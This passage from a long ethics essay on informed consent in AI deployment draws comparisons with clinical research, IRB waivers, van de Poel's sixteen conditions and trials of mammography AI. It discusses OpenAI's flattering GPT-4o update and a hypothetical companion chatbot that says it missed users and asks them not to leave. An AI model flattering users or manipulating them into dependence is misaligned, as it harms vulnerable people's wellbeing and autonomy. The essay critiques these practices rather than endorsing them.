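The GPT-4o update belongs in the first row. OpenAI restored the old version for everyone, but it couldn't undo any resignations made on the model's advice. Wrong decisions by banks, employers or public offices are usually easier to repair because there is a record of them and someone to complain to. EU law makes reversibility a condition of some tests of this kind. Repair still depends on the person finding out, since an applicant who never learns that software rejected her can't appeal.

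Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops gradually, and ending it abruptly can do harm. If a lonely man has come to rely on a chatbot for most of his conversation, switching it off leaves him with less company than before. A developer that discovers this may have to reduce his dependence slowly, as a doctor does with a drug that patients can't safely stop overnight. Limiting his reliance at the start, or at least warning him, would have been easier.

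Later improvements to a product can't help someone who has died. Compensation can support the family, but it can't make up for the loss to the person who bore the risk. It is reasonable to expect a company to look for warning signs of fatal harm before a wide release, and not to count on learning from deaths afterwards. Requiring no risk of death would be less reasonable, because it would rule out cars and most medicines.

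A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Once a developer publishes them, anybody can download the model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down the original file but not the copies. Publishing weights isn't harmful in itself, and it lets independent researchers examine a model and people keep a version they rely on even if the company wants to replace it. But the developer can no longer stop the deployment, and the ability to stop is one of van de Poel's conditions. A developer therefore needs better evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model on its own servers.

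### Does quick correction reduce the need for consent?

A doctor can't take back a drug a patient has swallowed, and a car maker may need months to recall a faulty model. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. One could argue that software companies therefore need less consent beforehand, because they can correct mistakes before the mistakes do much damage.

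The argument has some merit, because the total harm depends on how many people use the faulty version, how often it harms them and how long it stays in use. If a fault harms one user in 100,000 each week, a company with 1.2 billion users that fixes it in half a week will have harmed about 6,000 people. If the fix takes half a year, the number is about 312,000. For mistakes that are obvious and mostly annoying, such as a chatbot that praises bad poems, a fast correction probably protects users better than a consent form they wouldn't read.

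These calculations, though, should measure time from when the harm starts, not from when the company discovers it. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because the flattery was obvious and users complained in public. Slower harms have no such signs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people. No single message in the conversation looks unsafe, so a test that examines one answer at a time will miss the harm.

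OpenAI has been much slower to correct problems of this second kind. In May 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, it announced that the model could now use short notes about danger signs in a user's earlier conversations. In the company's own tests on difficult cases, this improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Its October 2025 update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide by an estimated 65%. These substantial improvements support the view that software gets safer in use, but they came too late for anyone harmed by the earlier versions. The figures also measure only the model's answers, so they don't show how many people stopped being in danger.

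A quick update can also introduce new faults. When OpenAI launched a teen mode for ChatGPT in August 2026, it promised stronger protection, including alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections worked, some failed and some had got worse. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and none of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent.

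OpenAI disputes the result. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, quotes the company's explanation that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answer that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the alerts during a crisis may receive none for the first few hours and not know why.

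Being able to end a test quickly also doesn't protect a person's authority over her own life. If she would have refused to take part, the company has still tested on her without asking. The lack of consent matters little when the test concerns the position of a button, but a good deal when it changes how a chatbot answers people in despair.

The speed of software is therefore a fair reason to ask for less consent only when a harm appears quickly, somebody is counting it, and people can recover from it. Starting with volunteers would also be practical at OpenAI's size. It would need 300,000 people to have a good chance of seeing a harm that affects one person in 100,000, which is only one in every 4,000 of its users.

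## Judging whether users have consented

The strongest objection to extending the consent rule to users is that a chatbot company's users have already volunteered, because nobody forced them to sign up. Adults may climb mountains and ride motorcycles without a review board's approval, and shops sell them the equipment without checking that they understand the risks. A patient depends on a doctor who knows far more than she does and may operate on her, whereas people who buy software have their own purposes, can compare products, and can delete the ones they dislike. Treating them like patients would be condescending and might keep them from something useful.

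Unlike a surgical patient, a user can also learn about the product by trying it. After a week with a chatbot, he knows how well it writes letters and whether he enjoys talking to it, which he could not have learned as well from a consent form.

A person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has agreed, without having to sign anything, to get a machine-written draft that may contain mistakes. But trying a product reveals only the faults that appear quickly. It doesn't show a user that the company trains its next model on his messages, or that he is in the half of users who got a more flattering version. How far his choice to use the product counts as consent therefore depends on what he knew, whether he could refuse and whether he can still withdraw.

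### What people know when they click "I agree"

Facebook and Koko's founder both pointed to the terms that users accept when they join. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested how much people know about such terms by asking 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Of these, 74% chose a "quick join" button that let them skip the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them.

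The terms included trap clauses that let NameDrop pass users' data to their employers and to the US National Security Agency, and that committed users to giving up their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed these clauses. Nine participants raised concerns about the child clause, but according to the blogger Jeff Sovern, who had seen an early draft of the study, they joined anyway. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that in a later version with older adults, 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney.

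One could object that people skip the terms because they trust the law to strike out anything outrageous, such as a clause demanding a kidney, and because they have other things to do. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, found that 57 of 70 digital services had policies that take an hour or more to read. The policies of TELUS, a Canadian telephone company, would take more than ten hours.

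So skipping the terms is often sensible, and people who skip them may still care what happens to them. But the experiment shows that a click is poor evidence that a user knows what the terms say. A user who accepts terms unread is trusting the company not to have put anything surprising in them. That trust can cover storing his password, but not an experiment on his mood, which he had no reason to expect.

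Terms of service also have a different purpose from a consent form. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks what people agree to when they click, and answers, "Nobody knows. Nobody reads." He adds that the user is mainly agreeing not to sue. The Common Rule forbids such wording in a consent form. Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016), in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry*, point out that online notices lack informed consent's grounding in research ethics. They contrast these notices with a 1971 guide from the American health department, the first in US policy to define what researchers must tell people. Researchers had to explain the procedures and identify the experimental ones, describe risks, benefits and alternatives, offer to answer questions, and say that subjects could leave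 at any time. Facebook's January 2012 policy fails the first requirement because it didn't mention research.

### Trial subjects often misunderstand too

Hospitals do better than websites at informing people, but not as well as the codes suggest. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of people in clinical trials or parents who had enrolled a child. About 76% knew they could withdraw, 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that chance decided who got which treatment. More than a third didn't realise that the treatment might not work, and understanding had not improved in thirty years.

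A few of the studies questioned participants years later, so some of these people had probably understood at the time and then forgotten. But forgetting can't explain everything. In *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial*, several patients believed that doctors had assigned them to a group after assessing their health, although patients and members of the public had helped design the materials. *The reality of informed consent*, another review, concludes that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they had agreed to.

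Some results are better. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, reports an average score of 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario, but it cautions that nobody has established what counts as a good score on its test.

Part of the trouble is bad writing. Ezekiel Emanuel, one of the three bioethicists who drew up the seven requirements for ethical research, tested this with Lopez-Rico and other colleagues in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026). They took the 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke drug and rewrote it with shorter sentences, plainer words and tables of risks. They also made a three-page summary. They gave each of 334 healthy adults one version at random, asked them to imagine that they were patients, and then tested them from memory with 14 questions.

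| Form | Words | Correct answers | Could name the most common risk | Felt well informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% | 93.2% |
| Rewritten, 14 pages | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% | 96.2% |
| Summary, 3 pages | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% | 95.9% |

The rewritten form more than doubled the share of people who could name the most common risk. The participants were not real patients and had no doctor or nurse to question, so their scores may differ from those in a clinic. As the last column shows, nearly everyone who read the original form felt well informed, yet fewer than a third could name the most common risk. This should worry anyone who treats users' satisfaction as evidence of consent.

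Trial subjects' poor understanding is a reason to add safeguards to both medical research and AI testing. A company could argue instead that if half of trial subjects don't understand randomisation, it is unfair to demand more of a chatbot's users. The main weakness of this argument is that a confused trial subject still has other protection, since a review board has judged the risks and a doctor is watching her. Users may have neither when an AI company tests a new version on them without their knowledge. The comparison with NameDrop is also loose, because trial subjects answered questions about the main facts of a study, while NameDrop's users missed clauses deep in a long text.

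The Belmont Report suggested that researchers may sometimes need to test whether subjects have understood. Few hospitals do this, but software makers could. A chatbot could ask a user two or three questions before it switched on an experimental feature, and explain again if he got them wrong. The questions would cost the company almost nothing per user, but it would lose any users who then said no.

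### People who cannot easily refuse

Consumer choice is a weak argument for consent when one person chooses the product and another has to use it. An employer that buys monitoring software has accepted the seller's terms, but its staff have not. If the employer asks for their consent, a clerk may agree only because she fears for her job. Her answer means more if her manager never learns who refused and her work continues as before whichever answer she gives.

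A pupil has even less freedom if his school sets homework that he must do with a chatbot. Unless the teacher offers an alternative, refusing means failing the assignment. Most pupils are also too young to consent. In research a parent normally decides, but a parent whose only local school requires the software isn't much freer to object than some of the parents at Willowbrook were. At home a child may sign up alone and give a false age. Signing up this way doesn't show that the child is able to consent or that a parent has agreed, and a company that knows it has many young users can't treat it as evidence of either.

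Patients often don't know that their care involves AI, so they don't know there is anything to refuse. Some ethicists argue that once AI is a normal part of care, patients implicitly consent to it by accepting treatment. Donahue rejects this argument in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*. He cites a study which found that about 65% of American hospitals used AI to help make predictions, such as which outpatients were at high risk, and that fewer than half of those hospitals checked their models for bias. He thinks nobody can assume that patients have agreed to worse care from an unchecked model, and he wants hospitals to tell patients about the AI and let them opt out.

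Besides bias, the implicit consent argument has the weakness that people can't implicitly agree to something they have never heard of. Patients accept routine blood tests without a form because they know roughly what a blood test is. But a practice can be routine in hospitals and still be unknown to patients.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes telling patients in their own language that a computer analysed their data, that it relied on patterns in data rather than a clinician's judgement of their case, and that they may ask for a person to review the result. A health worker could say this in less than a minute. The right to a human review helps patients little, however, if the clinic uses the software because it has no doctor.

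The patient in that clinic may still consent freely, since having only one good option doesn't make a choice involuntary. The clerk's case is different because her employer wants her agreement and can punish her for withholding it. An ordinary user may feel some pressure to have a chatbot because all his friends do, but the company isn't threatening him, and his consent can be valid if he knows what he is agreeing to.

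### Changes made after people agreed

Users can quit more easily than trial subjects, because deleting an app takes seconds and doesn't involve disappointing a doctor. But the product may change after a user agrees to it, and he may not get his data back if he leaves.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an unannounced update to GPT-4o, and by the weekend someone who had chosen ChatGPT for its level-headed advice was getting flattery instead. His original choice was informed, perhaps by a year's experience, but he had chosen a model that behaved differently. In a trial, researchers would have had to tell him about any new information on the risks.

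Asking users to consent again at every change would be useless, because chatbots change constantly and the NameDrop study found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms when signing up or to read later changes to them. It would make more sense to ask only when a change alters what a person reasonably relied on, such as what the system remembers about him or how it responds when he is in distress. The company could leave him on the old version until he answers. But if the old version is dangerous, the company should replace it at once and explain afterwards.

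*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) reports on interviews with AI practitioners who try to involve the public in their work. Many said they reminded people that they could withdraw at any time, and some confirmed consent again later. One developer, Charles, said many AI projects "do not require consent because it's this new space". Another believed in asking each person for permission to use their data but struggled to do so because her datasets were so large.

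Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, that person can't withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) call this the "temporality problem". They note that European data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, but the data's influence is spread across the model's parameters, and removing it may be impossible without retraining the model.

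Medical research has a milder form of this problem, since researchers often keep the results they collected before a subject left. Subjects can at least learn this before they join, and an AI company can give its users the same warning. It can also keep messages out of training unless the user agrees, or wait some weeks before using them to give the user time to change his mind. None of this helps with data used years ago to train existing models. In that case, a company can only stop adding to the problem and avoid overstating how complete deletion is.

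Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a "scope problem". An actor may record her voice for audiobooks, and the resulting model could then be used to make her appear to endorse a politician or give financial advice. She could limit her consent to audiobooks, and the company could keep to that limit. The harder cases involve what a company can infer from harmless facts. The American retailer Target inferred that some customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting advertisements for baby goods, and later found out that she was pregnant. A customer who agreed to let Target record her purchases did not know that the company could use them to infer a pregnancy.

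### When the makers don't know the risks

Even if a company's terms are clear and its users are free to refuse, it may not know which risks to warn them about. Martin and Schinzinger's proposal for engineering experiments required that people be able to get, in understandable form, the information "that a rational person would need". Van de Poel objects that this information may not exist for an experimental technology, because some risks are hard to estimate and others are unknown to everybody.

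Yampolskiy holds a more radical version of the same premise. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that if developers can't predict what a system is capable of, "you can't really verify that it's going to be safe". A program that books flights has predictable errors, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive, and developers can test for them. He sees no way to guarantee that a system capable of discovering new physics won't invent something harmful. He concluded that nobody should ever build general superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than all humans combined.

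His premise also leads to an argument about consent. If the makers of a system can't predict what it will do, they can't tell anyone what the risks are, so nobody can give informed consent to it, even if they are willing and read carefully.

How much this argument covers depends on what "predict" means. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as the inability to say precisely and consistently which actions a system will take to reach its goals, even if the goals are known. The paper offers a short proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, he could make the same decisions himself and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

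But consent doesn't require a forecast of every step. Someone who plays chess against a world champion can be confident that he will lose without being able to predict her moves. A patient decides whether to take a drug based on how often it helps and how often it harms, even though she can't follow what it does in each of her cells. The paper accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance and that people may learn to predict a system's overall outcome. For a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people have used for years, a company can describe many outcomes statistically, including how often it gives unsafe answers in tests.

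The argument is stronger when nobody has such a record. Past results are a poor guide to a system that can do things no earlier system could, or that acts for long periods on its own. The steps a sufficiently powerful system takes also matter, because they may cause harm even when everyone approved of the goal. Yampolskiy exempts narrow tools, such as a program that only works out how proteins fold, so the argument doesn't show that consent to AI is impossible in general. It gets stronger as systems become more capable and less like anything people have used before.

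### Consenting to uncertainty

In medical research, the first people to take a new drug can't be told what it does in humans, because nobody knows yet. If consent required that knowledge, every phase 1 trial would be unethical. Volunteers consent to the uncertainty instead. Researchers tell them what animal studies have shown, that other effects are possible and that nobody can list them all. A person who understands this can decide whether to accept the uncertainty.

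An AI company could ask for consent in the same way. Suppose it has given a companion chatbot a memory that lasts for years. It might tell adult volunteers that it has tested the memory for six weeks and doesn't know how a year of daily conversation will affect them. It might also promise to check on them every month and return them to the old version if they wish. People who join on these terms have given informed consent even though nobody knows the outcome.

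This requires the company to admit what it doesn't know. *Secondary Stakeholders* reports that people taking part in AI projects were nervous about unknown outcomes, so a company selling a product has a reason not to mention them. A disclaimer of guarantees in the terms is no substitute, because it determines who pays if something goes wrong, and a reader could accept it without suspecting that the company has never studied the effects of long use.

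Consent to uncertainty also covers only what remains unknown after reasonable tests. Phase 1 volunteers accept risks that animal studies couldn't reveal, but not dangers that the researchers chose not to look for. Even users who had knowingly agreed to try an unpredictable new version of GPT-4o could fairly have complained that OpenAI hadn't tested it for flattery, even though its staff had already been discussing the issue.

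Phase 1 trials also limit the unknown risks, because they are small and doctors watch the volunteers closely. A volunteer doesn't know what will happen to her, but she has a rough idea of how much harm she could suffer. Consent to unknown risks means much less when exposure has no limit, nobody is watching for harm, or the person can't leave.

The comparison with drug trials fails altogether when the danger falls on other people. A phase 1 volunteer risks her own health, but someone who releases an experimental agent onto the internet also puts at risk the companies whose servers it might enter, and he can't consent on their behalf. If Yampolskiy is right about superintelligence, the comparison gives no support at all, because the people who agreed to build or use such a system would be risking everyone's life.

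### Do people want to be asked?

Donahue expects hospitals to object that telling patients about AI is too much trouble and that most of them don't care. In reply he cites a recent poll in which more than half of registered American voters thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The poll is good evidence of distrust, but people can distrust AI without wanting to make a decision every time a hospital uses it.

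Surveys about research are more relevant, though they don't concern AI. Many people want to know whether they are in a study, and some of Meyer and colleagues' participants complained without prompting that nobody had asked or told the people affected by a test. Those complaints combine two different wishes. A hospital or company would have to notify people who want to be told, and give people who want to be asked a real alternative if they say no.

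People want only a limited amount of detail. In the study by Emanuel and colleagues, about 40% of those who got the original form found it too long. Only 2.9% of those who got the original form wanted to know more about the procedures, compared with 14.5% of those who got the three-page summary. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* similarly prefers a spoken sentence or a symbol on a phone screen to a long technical form that achieves disclosure "in name only".

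An early American rule made a similar distinction. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health opened a research hospital whose doctors had to explain each study aloud in terms the patient could follow. According to Sedenberg and Hoffmann, they needed a signature only if the procedure involved "unusual hazard". An AI company could likewise tell all users briefly that it tests new versions and what it does with their messages, and ask for consent only to the few changes that carry a serious or unfamiliar risk. People who have to approve every change will soon do so without reading, as most people did at NameDrop.

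## What can stand in for consent

American review boards can let researchers study people who haven't consented, as one did when the Vanderbilt team wanted to read patients' notes for signs of "AI psychosis". In return, the researchers have to accept other checks, few for a study with almost no risk and many for a trial on dying patients. A company that wanted to follow research ethics could use the same exceptions if its tests met the conditions.

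### When a board may waive consent

Under the current Common Rule, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a review board can waive consent only if a study meets five conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk. Researchers must be unable to carry it out "practicably" without the waiver. If they use information that identifies people, they must also be unable to carry it out practicably with the identities removed. The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and researchers must give subjects relevant information afterwards when appropriate. The board must document its findings.

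A board can also change what consent requires instead of dropping it, for example by letting researchers recruit people without telling them the study's exact purpose.

The rule doesn't define "practicably". Researchers plainly can't ask 200,000 former patients, some of whom have died. It is less clear whether asking counts as impracticable when it would be expensive, or when many people would say no. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) warns in an explanatory text that boards apply the conditions differently, especially in studies at several sites, so some may refuse a justified waiver and others grant an unjustified one. Boards can now also waive consent for minimal-risk trials of drugs and medical devices, under the FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

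The Common Rule lets a board waive consent for a study with more than minimal risk if the study examines public benefit programmes, state or local officials run or approve it, and it would otherwise be impracticable. The board must still find the risks reasonable in relation to the benefits. In principle, a state could get a waiver to test AI software that decides who receives housing support, although a family might lose its home because of a mistake. A university that wanted a waiver to study chatbot greetings would have to show that the risks were minimal.

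### Applying the conditions to two chatbot tests

The Common Rule doesn't bind most AI companies, but its conditions are a reasonable moral test of what they do. Suppose a company wants to spend two weeks comparing a brisk tone with a friendly one in answers to everyday questions. It also wants to test whether features that foster attachment make users of its companion chatbot keep their subscriptions longer. For six months, half of those users would get a version that says it missed them, messages them when they stay away and asks them not to leave when they say goodbye.

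| Condition for a waiver | Test of tone | Test of attachment features |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Probably met for everyday questions | Doubtful, especially for lonely users |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Met on a lenient reading | Hard to argue, since volunteers could agree to unannounced changes |
| Identities used only if necessary | Met if the company keeps only totals | Probably met, since it must follow the same people for months |
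| No harm to rights or welfare | Probably met | Doubtful, since the features work against a user's wish to stop |
| Information afterwards | Easy to give | Possible, but may hurt people |

On a sensible reading, a study meets the second condition if recruiting volunteers would be out of proportion to the risk. It probably would be for two weeks of brisker answers, but not for six months of simulated affection. On a stricter reading, the test of tone would fail too, because volunteers could also agree in advance to unannounced changes of tone, but then almost every comparison of two page layouts would need consent.

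A company might defend the attachment features by pointing out that many apps already send such messages. Minimal risk is judged partly against the risks of daily life, so by this argument a test would become acceptable once enough products did the same thing, and the standard would fall as products got more manipulative. Comparing the test's risks with those in the daily life of someone who doesn't use such products avoids this problem.

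The test of tone can also be unsafe, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o showed. The company running the test should exclude conversations with signs of crisis and stop if complaints rise.

### Deception and debriefing

The Common Rule has a separate exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree to them in advance. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have no reason to expect people to find them offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under various noise conditions. If the researchers deceive people about the purpose, the exemption applies only to subjects who have agreed to be kept unaware or misled.

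Agreeing to deception in advance is a workable compromise. The volunteers in the eight-week study of covert AI persuasion knew they might encounter persuasive messages, but not when. A company could offer its users the same choice.

Debriefing can correct a false belief and give people a chance to complain or withdraw their data, but it can't give back the choice they would have had beforehand. It also works badly if the deception was personal. A man who has spent six months talking to a chatbot that said it missed him may be hurt to learn that the company was measuring whether such messages kept him subscribed.

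A company can use this as a check by writing the debriefing message before the test starts. If its managers would be afraid to send the message, they probably expect that many users would have refused. The check is imperfect, since Meyer found that managers fear outrage even over harmless tests, but writing the message would at least force them to explain the test in words a user would understand.

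### Emergency research

American rules also let researchers expose people to serious risk without consent in an emergency. The FDA introduced this as a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The conditions in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* fit cases such as an ambulance service testing a new drug on patients whose hearts have stopped.

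The patients' lives must be in danger, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The patients must be unable to consent, with no time to reach anyone who can decide for them and no reasonable way to identify them before they fall ill. Animal studies and other evidence must suggest that the drug could help these patients directly, not only later ones.

In return, researchers have extra duties at every stage. Before the trial, they consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and publish its risks and expected benefits. During the trial, an independent committee monitors the data. For as long as the treatment could still work, the researchers try to reach someone who can consent for the patient, or at least a relative who can object. They tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and they publish the results.

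Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a handbook for the university's researchers, overstates the community's role when it says that the community in essence "consents". The rule requires researchers to consult the community but not to get its agreement, so a resident who objects at a public meeting could still be enrolled in the trial if she collapses the following week. Consultation gives people information and some influence, but the review board makes the decision.

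This exception is for researchers who can't know whom to ask for consent. A chatbot company might want to use it to test new replies to users who say they are about to kill themselves, because their lives are in danger and they may be unable to weigh a consent form. But the company already has accounts for its users and can ask them in a calmer moment whether they would accept such a test.

### Trials that assign whole clinics

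Some changes can't be tested on one patient at a time. If nurses start reminding doctors to wash their hands, everyone on the ward is affected. Researchers therefore sometimes run a cluster randomised trial, in which they randomly assign whole clinics or schools to one version of a practice or another.

In such a trial, consent involves several decisions. The clinic's director can give the required permission for the clinic to take part. Patients may still be able to refuse the treatment, and they can usually refuse to let researchers use their records. The director's permission doesn't replace these choices. Similarly, a head teacher who accepts a chatbot for her school doesn't consent on behalf of each pupil.

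Researchers shouldn't assign whole clinics to a treatment merely to avoid asking patients for consent, because this design exposes more people to get the same information. Patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient there adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar patients at the same clinic are. With 40 clinics, 100 patients in each and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the trial's 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 patients assigned one by one.

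Trials can also assign individual staff, rather than whole clinics, to different groups. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, compared clinicians with and without an AI tool that checked their decisions. A clinician can agree to use such a tool, but the diagnosis affects the patient, so the clinician's consent covers only part of the study's effects.

### How trials of medical AI handled consent

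Researchers have tested AI for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer, in stages matched to the risk, beginning with old images. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* used 272,008 mammograms that hospitals in southern Denmark had taken between 2014 and 2018. An ethics committee waived individual consent for this study and for *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covered the same region. Doctors had made their decisions years earlier, so the software couldn't affect the women's care, and the remaining risk was to their privacy.

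The Swedish MASAI trial went further by using AI in actual care. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish mammogram. In the trial, AI determined whether each image needed one reader or two, and also helped find suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to this procedure or the normal one between April 2021 and December 2022. The women learned about the study in their invitation to screening, and those who didn't opt out took part.

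An opt-out is weaker than informed consent, since a woman who does nothing may not have read the letter. The possible harm was also serious, because a single radiologist might miss a cancer that a second would have seen. But a doctor still read every image, the letter came before the test and refusing was easy, whereas Facebook neither warned its users nor let them opt out.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a review by cancer specialists, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Women screened with AI also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, a sign of what the first screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and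 1.76 without, which comes to about 82 and 93 women. This difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that AI did not make screening noticeably worse. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), concludes that health services may consider adopting the method.

A chatbot company could follow the same order. It could first run a new model on stored conversations from users who allow this, without sending anyone the answers. It could then tell users about a live test and let them opt out. The first stage would reveal less than it does for mammograms, because a different reply might have changed how the person continued the conversation, whereas a tumour looks the same whoever reads the image. An opt-out would be too weak for the test of attachment features, because the users most likely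 to be harmed may be the least likely to opt out.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Each of these exceptions assumes that researchers know roughly who the subjects are, which is often not the case for the technologies van de Poel's conditions are meant to cover. He derived the conditions by linking each provision of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for approving research to one of four principles from bioethics, then asking what each principle would require of a new technology.

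| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring that respects privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up<br>6. Flexibility, without lock-in<br>7. No weakening of society's ability to cope with surprises |
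| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits<br>9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment<br>12. Subjects can influence how it is set up, run and stopped<br>13. Subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

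Condition 8 requires less than a medical review board does. A board compares risks with benefits, but van de Poel thinks nobody knows enough about a new technology to do this, so he requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit to society. AI companies could easily meet that condition, since almost any useful product can be expected to bring some benefit. Protection for the public therefore has to come mainly from the limits on harm.

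Conditions 10 to 13 replace individual consent. A company that wants to test self-driving cars in a city would have to tell residents about the tests and get approval from an elected council. Residents would also need a say in where the cars drive and when the tests stop. In Tempe, a public decision like this would at least have let people ask how closely Uber supervised its drivers.

Martin and Schinzinger had made a similar proposal, in which a group represents people with shared interests and consents for them. Van de Poel objects that they leave unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, the veto problem returns. He doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent, though he thinks it may be justified as another way of respecting autonomy.

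He also recognises that a majority might demand unacceptable sacrifices from a few people. For example, a council could approve tests only in a poor district. He relies on the other conditions to prevent this: residents must have influence and be able to withdraw, vulnerable people must be protected, and hazards must be shared fairly.

The right to withdraw is the weakest of these safeguards. It is meant to protect individuals against the majority when collective approval replaces their consent, but the difficulties that rule out individual consent often make withdrawal impossible too.

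Van de Poel treats each condition on his list as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he accepts that experience may show that some need revising. This makes the list adaptable, but it also lets a company claim that its own case is an exception, so someone outside the company has to decide whether the reason is good enough.

### Turning the conditions into procedures for schools

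*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including Van de Poel, 2025) turns the sixteen conditions into procedures that ethics committees could use. How strict the rules are depends on how much of the teacher's work the software takes over, on a six-level scale. At level 2 the software gives supportive information while the teacher stays in control, and at level 6 it runs everything automatically.

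The first procedure is gradual testing, from a prototype to a field experiment and then to a larger one with representative pupils. Dekker and colleagues recommend this sequence at lower levels and require it from level 4, where the teacher starts to hand over supervision. The second is a search for side effects. Pupils and teachers need an easy way to report problems, and from level 4 researchers must also ask them about problems, with additional consent. In the third, researchers write down in advance why they expect the software to work, who is responsible and when they will stop.

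The fourth procedure is democratic oversight. Each experiment gets an advisory council of pupils, teachers or both, alongside the usual ethics committee. At level 2, these two bodies are enough. From level 3, either can refer the case to a public committee, and at level 6 they must. The procedure is modelled on American biosafety review, in which local committees can pass dangerous proposals to a national body that holds public hearings. Schools and universities could introduce the other procedures now, but this one would require a new committee, probably a national one.

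Dekker and colleagues keep informed consent and the right to withdraw, so their councils add to individual consent rather than replace it. This is sensible in a school, where researchers know every pupil's name. Dekker's team had not yet tried the procedures on real cases.

The scale measures the degree of automation, which isn't the same as the degree of harm, a weakness they partly concede when they call it crude. A fully automatic spelling game at level 6 would need a decision from the public committee, while a level 2 program that wrongly labels children as slow might need a decision only from the local bodies, although a teacher who believes the label could hold a child back for years. A better scale would also count how serious an error could be and whether anyone would notice it.

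### Asking the public about superintelligence

Collective approval matters most when nobody could withdraw. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute defines this as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists signatories including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

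The statement calls for both safety and consent, so a system would remain banned if either scientists considered it dangerous or the public rejected it.

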